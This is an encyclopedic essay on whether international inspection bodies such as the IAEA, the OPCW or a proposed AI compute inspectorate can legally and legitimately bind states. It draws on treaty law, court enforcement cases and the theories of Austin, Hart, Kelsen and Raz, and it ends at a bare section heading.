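# Whether international inspection bodies can bind states that develop advanced AI

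## What it means to bind a state, and what an inspection body is

An international inspection body is an organisation that states create by treaty and whose staff may enter sites in member states to check whether they comply. The two best known are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn safeguarded nuclear material to military use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the ban on chemical weapons. Researchers have proposed such a body for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but as of late 2026 no treaty gives anyone the right to inspect AI development.

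Lawyers say that a treaty binds a state once the state has a legal duty to perform it. People who ask whether an inspection body could bind the United States or China usually also mean that someone could enforce the duty, as a court can have officials take a citizen's property if she ignores a ruling. A state can have a legal duty even if nobody can enforce it in this way. Most of the confusion about "binding" international agreements comes from mixing up these two meanings.

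### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980, sets out the rules for making, keeping and leaving treaties. According to LegaCarta's treaty database entry on the convention, it codifies customary law, meaning rules that states already followed as law. Customary rules also apply to states that never joined the convention.

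Negotiators first agree on a text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, but adoption binds no state. States then sign. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet amount to consent to be bound. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature as a way to authenticate the text and show willingness to continue the process. Signing does create one duty. Until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state then consents by ratifying, which for a treaty among many states usually means depositing a formal document with the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. Where the treaty allows it,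 a state that never signed can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

Even then, the treaty may not take effect until other states ratify it. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Presumably the drafters saw little point in an atomic agency without the leading atomic states.

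Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention obliges its parties to perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Article 27 adds that a party cannot use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform. Suppose a state ratifies a treaty that lets inspectors into its laboratories, and its parliament later passes a law closing those laboratories to foreigners. Domestic law may then require guards to turn the inspectors away, but the state has still broken the treaty. Article 46 provides a narrow exception. A state can argue that its original consent was invalid because it violated the state's own rules on who may conclude treaties, but only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance.

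Treaty obligations depend on consent. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to them, and under Article 52, a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force is void. An amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it. The IAEA Statute is an exception, because an amendment takes effect for every member once the General Conference approves it by a two-thirds majority and two-thirds of the members ratify it. A member can therefore be bound by a rule it voted against, but the Statute lets a member that is unwilling to accept an amendment withdraw by written notice.

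A state that has consented to a treaty may leave it on whatever terms the treaty sets. When the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. The Convention itself offers a modest remedy against a party that stays in and commits a material breach. The other parties may suspend or end their own performance, under conditions set out in Article 60. Legal theorists disagree about why any of these rules should count as law for a state that has no ruler above it.

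### The parts of an inspection body

Both the IAEA and the OPCW have an assembly of all members, a smaller executive board, and a secretariat that employs the inspectors. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's assembly meets once a year and each member has one vote. The assembly tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If that fails, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours to allow another attempt, after which a two-thirds majority of those present and voting decides.

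Executive boards make most of the decisions. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, elected by the assembly for two years. Each of the five regional groups has a fixed number of seats, some of which normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries in the region. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On the IAEA's Board of Governors, the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced member of any listed region that has none of the ten. The assembly elects another 22. Most decisions need only a simple majority of those present and voting. Both bodies' rules reserve seats for the states with the most to inspect, but neither gives any state a veto.

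The secretariat consists of a director general and staff, including inspectors. They may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. These organisations are small for the work they do. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the OPCW's inspection force at about 100 international civil servants, and the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

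States can also inspect each other with no organisation in between. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states in two-party treaties used each other's inspectors in 95% of cases. States in treaties with many parties used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections and partly to politics, since a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as an adversary's accusation. Mutual inspection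 involves no body that could claim authority over the parties, so neither success nor failure at Votkinsk would show whether such a body can bind states.

### Verifying, finding a breach, and enforcing

A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) defined verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. That judgement has no consequences until someone with the authority to do so turns it into a formal finding of non-compliance and someone acts on the finding. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, stresses how clearly the Chemical Weapons Convention divides these responsibilities among the OPCW's organs. The convention's enforcement powers come mainly from its *Article XII*. The IAEA's enforcement powers come from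 Articles XII and XIX of its Statute and concern states that have accepted its safeguards or assistance.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying | Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board | The secretariat carries out inspections and tells the Executive Council of doubts it could not resolve with the state |
| Finding a breach | The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and calls on the state to remedy it | The Executive Council considers the case and can ask the state to put things right by a set date; the assembly also reviews compliance |
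| Enforcing | The Board reports to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly; it can cut assistance and call for the return of materials; the assembly can suspend membership rights | The assembly can restrict or suspend the state's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures, and take grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council |

The powers in the bottom row are limited. The OPCW can suspend a member's rights by its own decision, but it can only recommend that other states take collective measures against that member, and Article VIII forbids it to expel anyone. For anything harsher, both bodies must refer the case to the United Nations or to governments.

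The line between verification and enforcement is not always clear. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, prefers to treat compliance and enforcement as a continuum. In her example, a treaty requires a state to admit international officials to its prisons. When the state opens the doors, it is complying, but one can equally say that the international body is enforcing the treaty. Her point about the vocabulary is fair, but the organs in the table are different groups of people with different powers. An inspectorate can do its part perfectly and still hand its evidence to a board that votes the wrong way or does not vote at all.

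Even the middle row has been disputed. According to Dorn and Scott (2000), the United States accepted that the OPCW's members might discuss compliance, but maintained that the final decision rests with each state. Dorn and Scott nonetheless thought it highly likely that the OPCW's organs would make decisions on non-compliance and that these would count as legally authoritative. If the American view is right, an executive board's finding is closer to an influential opinion than to a binding ruling.

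### How a court binds a citizen

An unpaid debt offers a comparison. A builder fits a kitchen, and the customer refuses to pay the 8,000 euros they agreed on. The details vary by country, but the process is roughly the same. The builder files a claim and the customer receives a summons. The court has jurisdiction because she lives there, whether or not she accepts it. The judge can rule without her if she stays away. If she appears and loses, she can appeal within a deadline, but once the appeals run out the ruling stands, even if she still thinks it is wrong.

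If the customer does not pay, the builder can apply for enforcement. Her bank may then have to hand over money from her account, or her employer may have to withhold part of her wages. A bailiff may take her car and sell it at auction, and if she blocks the way he can call the police. She cannot withdraw from the law of debt by notifying the court. If she moves abroad, the bailiff can still seize the flat she leaves behind. The builder could have brought the same claim in the same court against a bank or a cabinet minister.

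Five features of the court's authority appear in this story, and they serve as the yardstick for inspection bodies from here on.

1. The court has jurisdiction without case-by-case consent. States can come some way towards this by consenting in advance: Article XVII of the IAEA Statute sends unsettled disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, unless the parties agree on another way to settle them.
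2. Its rulings are final. At some point the argument about who was right ends, and the losing side's own opinion no longer counts in law.
3. Officials carry the rulings out, and they do not need the debtor's cooperation.
4. There is no lawful exit. The debtor cannot end her duty by giving notice, as a state can under many treaties.
5. The law applies equally to the strong, so that wealth or office does not put a defendant beyond the court.

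Real courts fall short of this. A debtor with nothing to seize pays nothing, a rich defendant can drag a case out for years, and many legal systems protect government property from seizure. So the yardstick measures authority, and a court that scores high on it may still not get the builder his money. An inspection body might also have one or two of the features without the rest. Dunworth notes that the international system has no supreme body with general authority to impose sanctions for non-compliance. Each treaty has to supply its own substitutes, within the limits of general international law.

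### Training compute, chips and data centres

Developers train an advanced AI model by having a computer process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training runs on AI chips, which are processors that perform many of these operations in parallel. One Nvidia H100, a widely used chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> of them per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That many chips need a data centre, a building or group of buildings with the power, cooling and fast connections to make them work as one machine.

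Compute is an appealing target for inspection because it is physical, countable and concentrated. Ten thousand chips fill a hall and draw megawatts of electricity, so they are harder to hide than an algorithm, which someone can copy onto a memory stick. Only a few companies in the world can make the chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore make continuous monitoring of compute the main layer of a future AI treaty, with site visits as a backup. They also point out that the analogy with older treaties is imperfect. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so finding it is strong evidence of a breach, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

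## Whether law can bind a state that has no ruler above it

### Austin's argument and the replies to it

A state that promises to admit inspectors has no ruler above it who could make it keep that promise. The English jurist John Austin argued in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832) that, for this reason, the rules between states are not law. He defined law in the strict sense as the rules that political superiors set for political inferiors. His argument has four steps.

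1. Every law is a command that a sovereign gives to its subjects and backs with a threat of harm.
2. A sovereign is a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else.
3. Independent states have no common sovereign.
4. Therefore the rules between independent states are not law.

Austin called international law "positive morality". *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson 2009) recounts that he thought it closer to the laws of honour and fashion than to a real legal system. A state that turns inspectors away may provoke other states to retaliate, just as a guest who ignores a dress code may not be invited again, but on this view neither has broken a law.

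The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), rejected the first. He imagined a gunman who threatens to shoot someone unless he hands over his money. If the victim pays, people would say that he was obliged to pay, but not that he had an obligation to. The threat explains the payment without creating a duty. A duty can also remain when the threat is gone. For example, a debtor who hides where no bailiff will ever find her still owes the money.

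Hart held that a duty exists where people accept a rule as a common standard, press one another to follow it and treat a breach as grounds for criticism. In chapter X of *The Concept of Law*, he argued that states treat international law this way. They base claims on its rules and cite a breach when they demand compensation. A government accused of violating a treaty usually denies the facts or disputes what the treaty means, and rarely answers that treaties do not bind it.

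Hart also thought that Austin reasoned about sovereignty in the wrong order. Austin's second premise frees a sovereign from legal duties by definition, so no evidence about how states behave could count against it. For Hart, a sovereign state is independent in certain matters, and only the rules between states can show which ones. A state that accepts inspections gives up some independence but remains a state.

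Hart did concede to the sceptics that international society has no legislature, no courts that can hear a case without the parties' consent and no organised system of sanctions. He also doubted that it has a "rule of recognition", an accepted test of what counts as a rule of the system. He therefore regarded international law as a set of legal rules but not a legal system. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, objects that Hart compared international law mainly with private and criminal law, and that the contrast weakens when constitutional law is included. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *International Law*, also finds Hart obtuse about the rule of recognition, but credits him with insight into sovereignty and the lack of organised sanctions.

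The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen agreed with Austin that law must be coercive, but he argued that international law already had sanctions in the form of reprisals and war. If one state breaks a treaty and another freezes its assets in response, the freeze would normally be illegal, but the law permits it as a response to the earlier wrong. On Kelsen's account, the second state is acting as an organ of the legal order, much as a victim's family did in societies without police. He called such an order primitive because it leaves enforcement to the injured party. The UN Charter has since ruled out armed reprisals, and the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) require countermeasures to be proportionate and stay short of force.

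Kelsen's answer relies on the injured party to enforce the law, so a weak state can do little against a strong one. Goldsmith and Levinson cite the political theorist Hans Morgenthau, who added that a strong state can also punish a weak one for a breach that never happened. Of the five features of court authority, Kelsen's system is least able to supply equal application to the strong.

### Constitutional law has no enforcer either

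Even if Hart and Kelsen are right that treaties create legal duties, a powerful government may still ignore those duties. The customer who owes 8,000 euros for her kitchen can't ignore her debt in the same way. Goldsmith and Levinson reply that debt law is the wrong comparison, because the state's judges and police apply it to private people, whereas a treaty governs the state itself. Constitutional law is the closer domestic comparison. It also governs the state, and nobody stands above the government to enforce it either. A supreme court is part of the state and has no money or soldiers of its own.

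Austin saw this and, to be consistent, classed constitutional law as positive morality too. A sceptic who says treaties cannot bind the United States because nobody can force it to comply has to say the same about its Constitution.

In 1788 James Madison, one of the U.S. Constitution's main drafters, feared that a bill of rights would be a set of "parchment barriers" that any determined majority could break. His remedy was to give rival officials a personal interest in checking one another, so that the rules would hold without an outside enforcer. Goldsmith and Levinson argue that scholars of international law have reached very similar explanations of why states comply.

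The explanation that gives law the least credit is that it often requires what the powerful wanted anyway. The US Supreme Court has seldom opposed a united national majority, and many of the states that renounced nuclear weapons neither wanted nor were able to build them. Other rules hold because rivals expect to need them later. A party in power, for example, tolerates its opponents' speech because it will one day be in opposition. But the powerful sometimes comply against their own interests. Populous American states accept having the same number of senators as small ones, and popular presidents leave office after two terms.

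Goldsmith and Levinson take no position on how well either kind of law works. They also accept that international law may have the harder task, because states differ more in their interests and values than the factions inside one country do. Dennis Patterson, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell, objected that game theory can explain why states comply with law but cannot settle whether they have any obligation to. Levinson (2024) has since developed the comparison into a book, *Law for Leviathan*.

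Comparing treaties with constitutions may show that treaties bind governments about as well as constitutions do, or that constitutions bind governments less than most people assume. To find out which, one has to look at what happens when a government disobeys its own courts.

### When American judges hold their government in contempt

A judge can find a party that disobeys an order in contempt of court, and can then impose fines or jail until it complies. In *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, Parrillo (2018) examined what happens when that party is a US federal agency. His team reviewed more than 650 judicial opinions that seriously considered contempt against an agency and found 67 cases with a contempt finding, some of which higher courts later overturned. In court dockets since about 1990, the team found more than 1,400 suits in which someone had started contempt proceedings against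 an agency or official, and another 15 contempt findings.

American judges were thus willing to declare their government in contempt, but the penalties almost never survived. Judges tried thirteen times to fine an agency or set a schedule of fines. Higher courts or other supervising bodies blocked ten of these attempts, and the other three involved tiny sums that nobody appealed. In four cases a judge jailed an official or credibly threatened to, but no official spent more than a few hours in custody. Courts personally fined officials in nine cases. In three of those, the agency had truly disobeyed and the fines stood, at between $2,000 and $6,500 in 2017 dollars.

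The most dramatic case came in 1951, when the Secretary of Commerce used aggressive tactics to avoid complying with a judgment. An appeals court came within two days of jailing him. Supreme Court justices then granted several delays, and the plaintiffs settled at a large discount. Justice Jackson, who dissented, accused his colleagues of signalling that they lacked the will to punish a lawbreaking government.

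Private companies get no such protection. When IBM failed to comply with an order to hand over documents, a judge set fines of $150,000 a day, about 5% of its average daily earnings, and IBM apparently complied after its appeals failed. American states fall in between. An appeals court upheld daily fines against Pennsylvania's welfare department in 1982, and the department paid more than $1.2 million that it never got back. Federal courts can evidently fine a government, but they rarely do, and they almost never let a fine against the federal government stand.

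Parrillo nevertheless concludes that contempt findings have a substantial, if imperfect, deterrent effect. Officials work among people who believe that governments obey courts, so a finding shames them. The Justice Department's lawyers also need to protect their reputation with judges they will face again. Parrillo found many agencies that acted quickly once someone merely asked for a contempt finding. These examples show that shame can work, but not how often, and some of the agencies may have been about to comply anyway.

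He also identified two weaknesses in shame, which depends on a general belief that official disobedience is rare and on officials caring what the legal community thinks of them. Events in 2026 have tested both. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (Just Security, 2026) cites a June count of at least 740 immigration detention cases in which the government had not complied with court orders. In April a divided appeals panel ended a judge's criminal contempt inquiry into deportation flights (PBS News, *Appeals court orders judge to end contempt investigation of deportation flights*, 2026). The ruling fits the pattern Parrillo described, in which higher courts step in before a penalty takes effect.

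A Californian case from the same year looks much like an inspection. A judge had ordered the government to copy the contents of phones that immigration agents used during 15 operations. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *Federal judge holds government in civil contempt* (2026), 885 agents said in a questionnaire that they had used their personal phones on duty. Of these agents, 88 agreed to have their phones copied, but by late June the government had not copied any. Its lawyer argued that personal phones were outside its control. In July another judge imposed a fine of $500 a day, and the government gave notice of a payment of $3,500 for seven days, a trivial sum for a national government.

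An American court cannot reliably obtain evidence that its own government's employees carry in their pockets, so it seems unfair to dismiss international inspection for lacking a police force. But the comparison doesn't settle how well inspection would work, because American officials answer to voters and to a large legal profession that expects them to obey judges. An international body has to find other sources of pressure.

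### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if both states have consented. They can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute or by ratifying a treaty that sends disputes about it to the court. A state can also file a declaration under Article 36 of the court's Statute accepting the court's jurisdiction over future disputes with other states that have done the same. Fewer than half of the UN's members have such a declaration in force, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

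Once the court has jurisdiction, its judgment is final and cannot be appealed. Article 94 of the UN Charter commits every member to comply with the court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If a state does not comply, its opponent can go to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", recommend or decide on measures. The Council has no duty to act, and any permanent member can veto a decision to do so.

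*Nicaragua v. United States* tested every part of this arrangement. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of its harbours. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in a 1946 declaration that required six months' notice to end. Three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States announced that the declaration would immediately stop covering disputes with Central American states. The court held the United States to its notice period and took the case. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985 and later that year gave notice that it was ending the declaration.

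In June 1986 the court ruled against the United States in its absence, finding that it had broken customary international law and owed Nicaragua reparation. Nicaragua then took the judgment to the Security Council. In October eleven members voted for a resolution calling for compliance, but the United States vetoed it. A new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to Washington, dropped the case in 1991, and the United States never paid compensation under the judgment.

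The case shows that advance consent has some force, since the United States could not escape a suit by changing its mind three days beforehand. But little followed from this, because after losing, the United States withdrew its advance consent for future cases and used its own vote to block enforcement.

Most defendants behave better than this, though how much better depends on how compliance is measured. *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (Ginsburg and McAdams 2004) puts compliance with the court's judgments at roughly two-thirds. *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon 2007) concludes that almost all of the decisions achieved "substantial compliance". That standard is looser than full and prompt performance, so the choice of standard can change how a case is counted.

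When scholars measure compliance matters just as much. In 1949 the court ordered Albania to compensate Britain for two warships that had struck mines in the Corfu Channel, and Albania did not settle until 1992. In 2002 the court awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon. Nigeria at first rejected the ruling, but it began to withdraw in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008. A scholar would have had to count the Nigerian case as a failure in 2004 but could have counted it as a success in 2009.

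The measured rate of compliance with the International Court of Justice also depends on whether it includes interim orders, which the court issues while a case is pending. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia continued them. A rate that covers only final judgments leaves out such cases.

All of these figures also suffer from selection bias. Libya withdrew its troops from the Aouzou Strip, a large territory, within months of losing its case against Chad in 1994, and UN observers watched it do so. But both governments had agreed to let the court decide who owned the strip. An inspection body would need its rulings to hold against a state that wants no ruling, and *Nicaragua* is a better guide to that situation than the average.

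### The Court of Justice of the European Union

The Court of Justice of the European Union comes closest to being a court with real authority over states. EU members accept its jurisdiction when they join and cannot opt out of particular cases. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can sue a member government there without that government's agreement.

Much of the court's strength comes from two judgments of the 1960s. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), a Dutch company challenged a higher duty on a chemical imported from Germany because the EU's founding treaty forbade new increases. The court held that the company could rely on the treaty directly before a Dutch judge, a principle known as direct effect. *Costa v ENEL* (1964) established supremacy, which requires national judges to apply EU law when it conflicts with national law.

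In the earlier example, a parliament passes a law closing its country's laboratories to foreign inspectors. If the inspection treaty had direct effect and supremacy, someone with a right under it could challenge that law in a local court, and the judge would have to set it aside. Guards who still kept the inspectors out would be disobeying their own country's courts.

The United States shows what happens without this link. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the country had to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexican nationals, because the authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. One of them, José Medellín, asked the US Supreme Court to enforce the ruling. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the justices accepted that the ruling created an international obligation but held that it was not automatically enforceable in American courts, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

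The EU court can impose financial penalties on a member state that stays in breach of EU law, usually after two rounds of proceedings. The court first declares that the state has broken the law. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can return to court and ask for a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both.

Hungary went through both rounds over asylum. In December 2020 the court found that Hungary had restricted access to asylum procedures and unlawfully detained applicants. Hungary did not do enough to comply, and in June 2024 the court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day of delay. After Hungary missed the deadline for the lump sum, the Commission began the process in September 2024 of deducting the €200 million from EU money due to Hungary. It could recover the daily penalty the same way, without Hungary's cooperation, because the EU already held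 the money.

But collecting the money is easier than changing the policy. At €1 million a day, another year of defiance costs €365 million, and a government can decide that the policy is worth it. Poland's case is slightly more hopeful. In October 2021 the court imposed an interim penalty of €1 million a day over a disciplinary chamber that threatened judges' independence. Poland refused to pay, the Commission deducted the money, and in 2022 Poland abolished the chamber. The court found the reform incomplete and halved the penalty instead of lifting it. The EU was also withholding billions in pandemic recovery funds at the time, so the daily penalty was not the only pressure on Poland.

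Measured against the five features of court authority, the three arrangements compare as follows.

| | US federal courts over federal agencies | International Court of Justice | EU Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction without case-by-case consent | Largely, since Congress has waived immunity for most suits that do not seek damages | Only where states have consented in advance | Yes, for every member |
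| Final rulings | Yes, after appeals | Yes | Yes, though some national constitutional courts claim the last word |
| Officials who carry rulings out | Marshals, who belong to the executive; higher courts usually block penalties first | None of its own; the Security Council may act | National judges and officials; the Commission can deduct penalties |
| No lawful exit | Yes | No, states can end their advance consent | No, members can leave the EU |
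| Equal application to the strong | Gentler treatment than companies or American states receive | Permanent members can veto enforcement | Yes in law, but deductions work only against states with EU money due to them |

The EU court relies largely on national judges to apply its rulings in everyday cases, and those judges can refuse. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared that the EU court had exceeded its powers in a judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, and that the judgment did not bind Germany. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal went further in October 2021, when it found parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. The supremacy of EU law works as long as most national judges accept it, and a government that takes control of its own courts can weaken it.

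Collecting the money depends on membership in much the same way. The Commission could deduct the fine from its payments to Hungary because Hungary had signed up to a common budget that pays it large sums every year. If the United States and China joined an inspection body, they would probably be its largest funders, so it could not collect a fine by withholding payments to them.

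## What would entitle an inspection body to be obeyed

The European Commission could deduct Hungary's fine whether or not Hungarians thought the EU court deserved to be obeyed. An inspection body without that power would depend much more on governments accepting that it has a right to be obeyed, which philosophers call legitimacy.

Legitimacy is separate from legal validity. Suppose a state ratifies an inspection treaty and the inspectors then sell what they learn to its commercial rivals. The state may still have a legal duty to admit them until it suspends or leaves the treaty, but few people would say the inspectors deserve its cooperation. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) points out that legitimacy is also separate from popularity, since people can be wrong about who has a right to rule.

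Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution has that right if its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if the people subject to the rules have "content-independent" reasons to follow them or at least not to interfere. Such reasons don't depend on whether the particular rule is a good one. For example, someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has a content-independent reason to follow even the rules she finds silly. A government that admits inspectors only when it already thinks the visit is a good idea is not treating them as an authority.

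### Consent

The philosopher John Locke argued that adults, unlike children, come under political authority only by consenting to it. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, defends this view and argues that people's interest in having a state is not enough to give the state a right to govern them. David Hume objected that hardly anyone has ever consented. He compared a subject who stays in his country to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

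Hume's objection is much weaker against treaties, because there are only about 200 states, and each has lawyers and can ratify in writing or decline. Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, builds on Locke to argue that actual consent is a possible and appropriate source of legitimacy for much of international law. He makes an exception for a narrow set of *jus cogens* norms, rules that no treaty can set aside, such as the ban on genocide. States may enforce these without the violator's consent. A limit on training compute is not such a norm, so on Lister's view an AI inspectorate would presumably need the consent of the states it inspects.

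Consent can bind states only if some rule binds them whether or not they accepted it. The usual reason given for why ratification binds a state is that agreements must be kept. If that rule binds only the states that have consented to it, their consent to the rule needs the same explanation, and so on without end. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, calls this a "fatal regress". She raises it about legal validity, following Hart, but it applies equally to morality.

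A follower of Locke can accept this. Perhaps states should keep their word because others rely on it. If China opens its data centres because the United States promised to do the same, and the United States then closes its own, China has revealed secrets and received nothing in return. On this view, consent creates the duty to admit inspectors because of a more basic rule against betraying those who rely on a promise.

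Besson takes another objection from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that people can consent to do wrong. For example, two governments could ratify a treaty creating an inspectorate to report on programmers' political opinions. Both would have genuinely consented, but the inspectorate would still have no right to be obeyed. So consent alone can't give an inspection body that right.

States also consent under pressure. Unlawful force makes a treaty void, but governments can apply pressure without force. Pellet observes in *Consenting Is Not Willing* that a state may consent to a rule it does not want because it has no real choice. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a weak democracy would lose so much by staying out that its membership is hardly voluntary. Something similar could happen with AI if the countries that make AI chips sold them only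 to states that admitted inspectors.

Defenders of consent can reply that selling chips only to states that sign is an offer, not a threat. If the sellers were free to keep their chips, they are also free to attach a condition, and a state that accepts hard terms has still consented. That reply is less convincing when a few sellers control something every economy needs. The concern about pressure applies least to the United States and China, because hardly anyone could coerce them into signing. Consent would therefore give an inspection body a better claim over the two strongest states than over most of the others.

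A state ratifies a treaty once, and an executive board may then make decisions under it for decades, some of them against that state's vote. The state did agree to the voting procedure, but Buchanan and Keohane object that voters' influence weakens with every step of delegation until it is "merely nominal". This objection is more serious when the body has more discretion. An inspector who counts the chips in a hall is doing what the parties agreed to. A board that extends an old treaty to a training method nobody had thought of when it was written has a weaker claim to their consent. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could periodically reaffirm their consent. This would keep the consent current, but it would also give every state a regular opportunity to leave.

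Besson reverses the usual role of consent. In her view, international law has authority on other grounds, mainly because it lets states coordinate when they reasonably disagree. A democratic state's refusal to consent is an exception to that authority, because people have an equal say only within democratic states, and overriding the refusal would deprive citizens of their voice. A state cannot use the exception to escape absolute duties such as the ban on torture. In *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law* (2023), Besson restated her central claim that states' duty to obey international law does not come from their choice to submit to it.

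Only democratic states can invoke this exception. If an inspection treaty had authority on other grounds, the United States could still refuse to be bound by it, but China, which few political scientists classify as a democracy, apparently could not. That doesn't make the theory false, but no Chinese government would accept the theory as the justification for a joint inspectorate.

### Raz's service conception

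Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people it governs. Under his normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself. *The Service Conception* sets out a further independence condition, which requires that the matter be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women would choose for themselves, but that gives him no authority over whom they marry.

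If two rival states have agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of compute, there is a case for accepting an inspector's findings of fact.

1. Each state has good reason to respect the limit as long as the other does.
2. To act on that reason, each needs to know what the other is doing.
3. Neither can rely on the other's word, because an honest state and a cheating state would both say that they were complying.
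4. An inspector with access to both states' data centres can find out more reliably than either state could from outside.
5. Each state therefore acts better on its own reasons if it accepts the inspector's findings.

A state would have to defer to the inspector, not just listen to him. Suppose its spies judge correctly in 70 cases out of 100, and the inspector in 95. If the state follows the inspector, it makes 5 mistakes. If it overrules him whenever its spies disagree, it is following its spies in every case, and it makes 30.

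An inspector can give an honest state credibility, which even a powerful state can't gain by repeating its denials. The state learns nothing new about itself from the finding, because it already knows whether it is cheating.

This argument has two gaps. First, Raz's theory is mainly about directives that tell people what to do, whereas a finding of fact tells states what to believe. The treaty would have to attach rules of conduct to the findings, for instance by forbidding retaliation against a state that the inspectors have cleared. Second, on Raz's account, people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. To meet it, Beijing would need a way to know that the inspector is right 95 times out of 100. The two governments could test him by hiding known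 quantities of chips at trial sites and counting how many he finds. Good results would be evidence of his skill, but weaker evidence of his honesty in a real dispute.

An order to stop is harder to justify. Before telling a state to halt a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous, the body would have to weigh that danger against the model's medical, commercial and military value. Its access to data centres doesn't make it better at this than the state's own government, and no trial with known answers can test how well it judges danger. The independence condition is also harder to meet, since a people may reasonably want to decide for itself on matters as large as its own defence, even if it sometimes decides badly.

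The best reply is that an inspection body can coordinate rivals. If each rival has reason to pause only when the other does, a body that orders both to stop at the same moment can bring about a pause that neither could achieve alone. This works well when the order applies a limit the parties set in advance, because the body then does little more than establish the facts. But it works badly when the body has to rely on its own judgement of a danger nobody foresaw, which is when an order to stop might matter most.

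Raz had individuals in mind, and it isn't obvious that his theory carries over to states. John Tasioulas, in *The Legitimacy of International Law* (2010), defends the theory as the right test for international law. Under this theory, a body can have authority over one state and not another, or on one subject and not another. A state with excellent spies would learn less about its rivals from an inspector than a state with none, and so would have less reason to defer to him. But it would need him just as much to vouch for its own conduct.

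In *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, Scherz raises the more basic question of what reasons for action states have. If a state's only reasons are its national interests, a government that expects to win an AI race by cheating has good reason to deceive the inspectors, and they have no authority over it. Anyone who wants to use Raz's theory against such a government has to say that states also have moral reasons, including duties to people in other countries.

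### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

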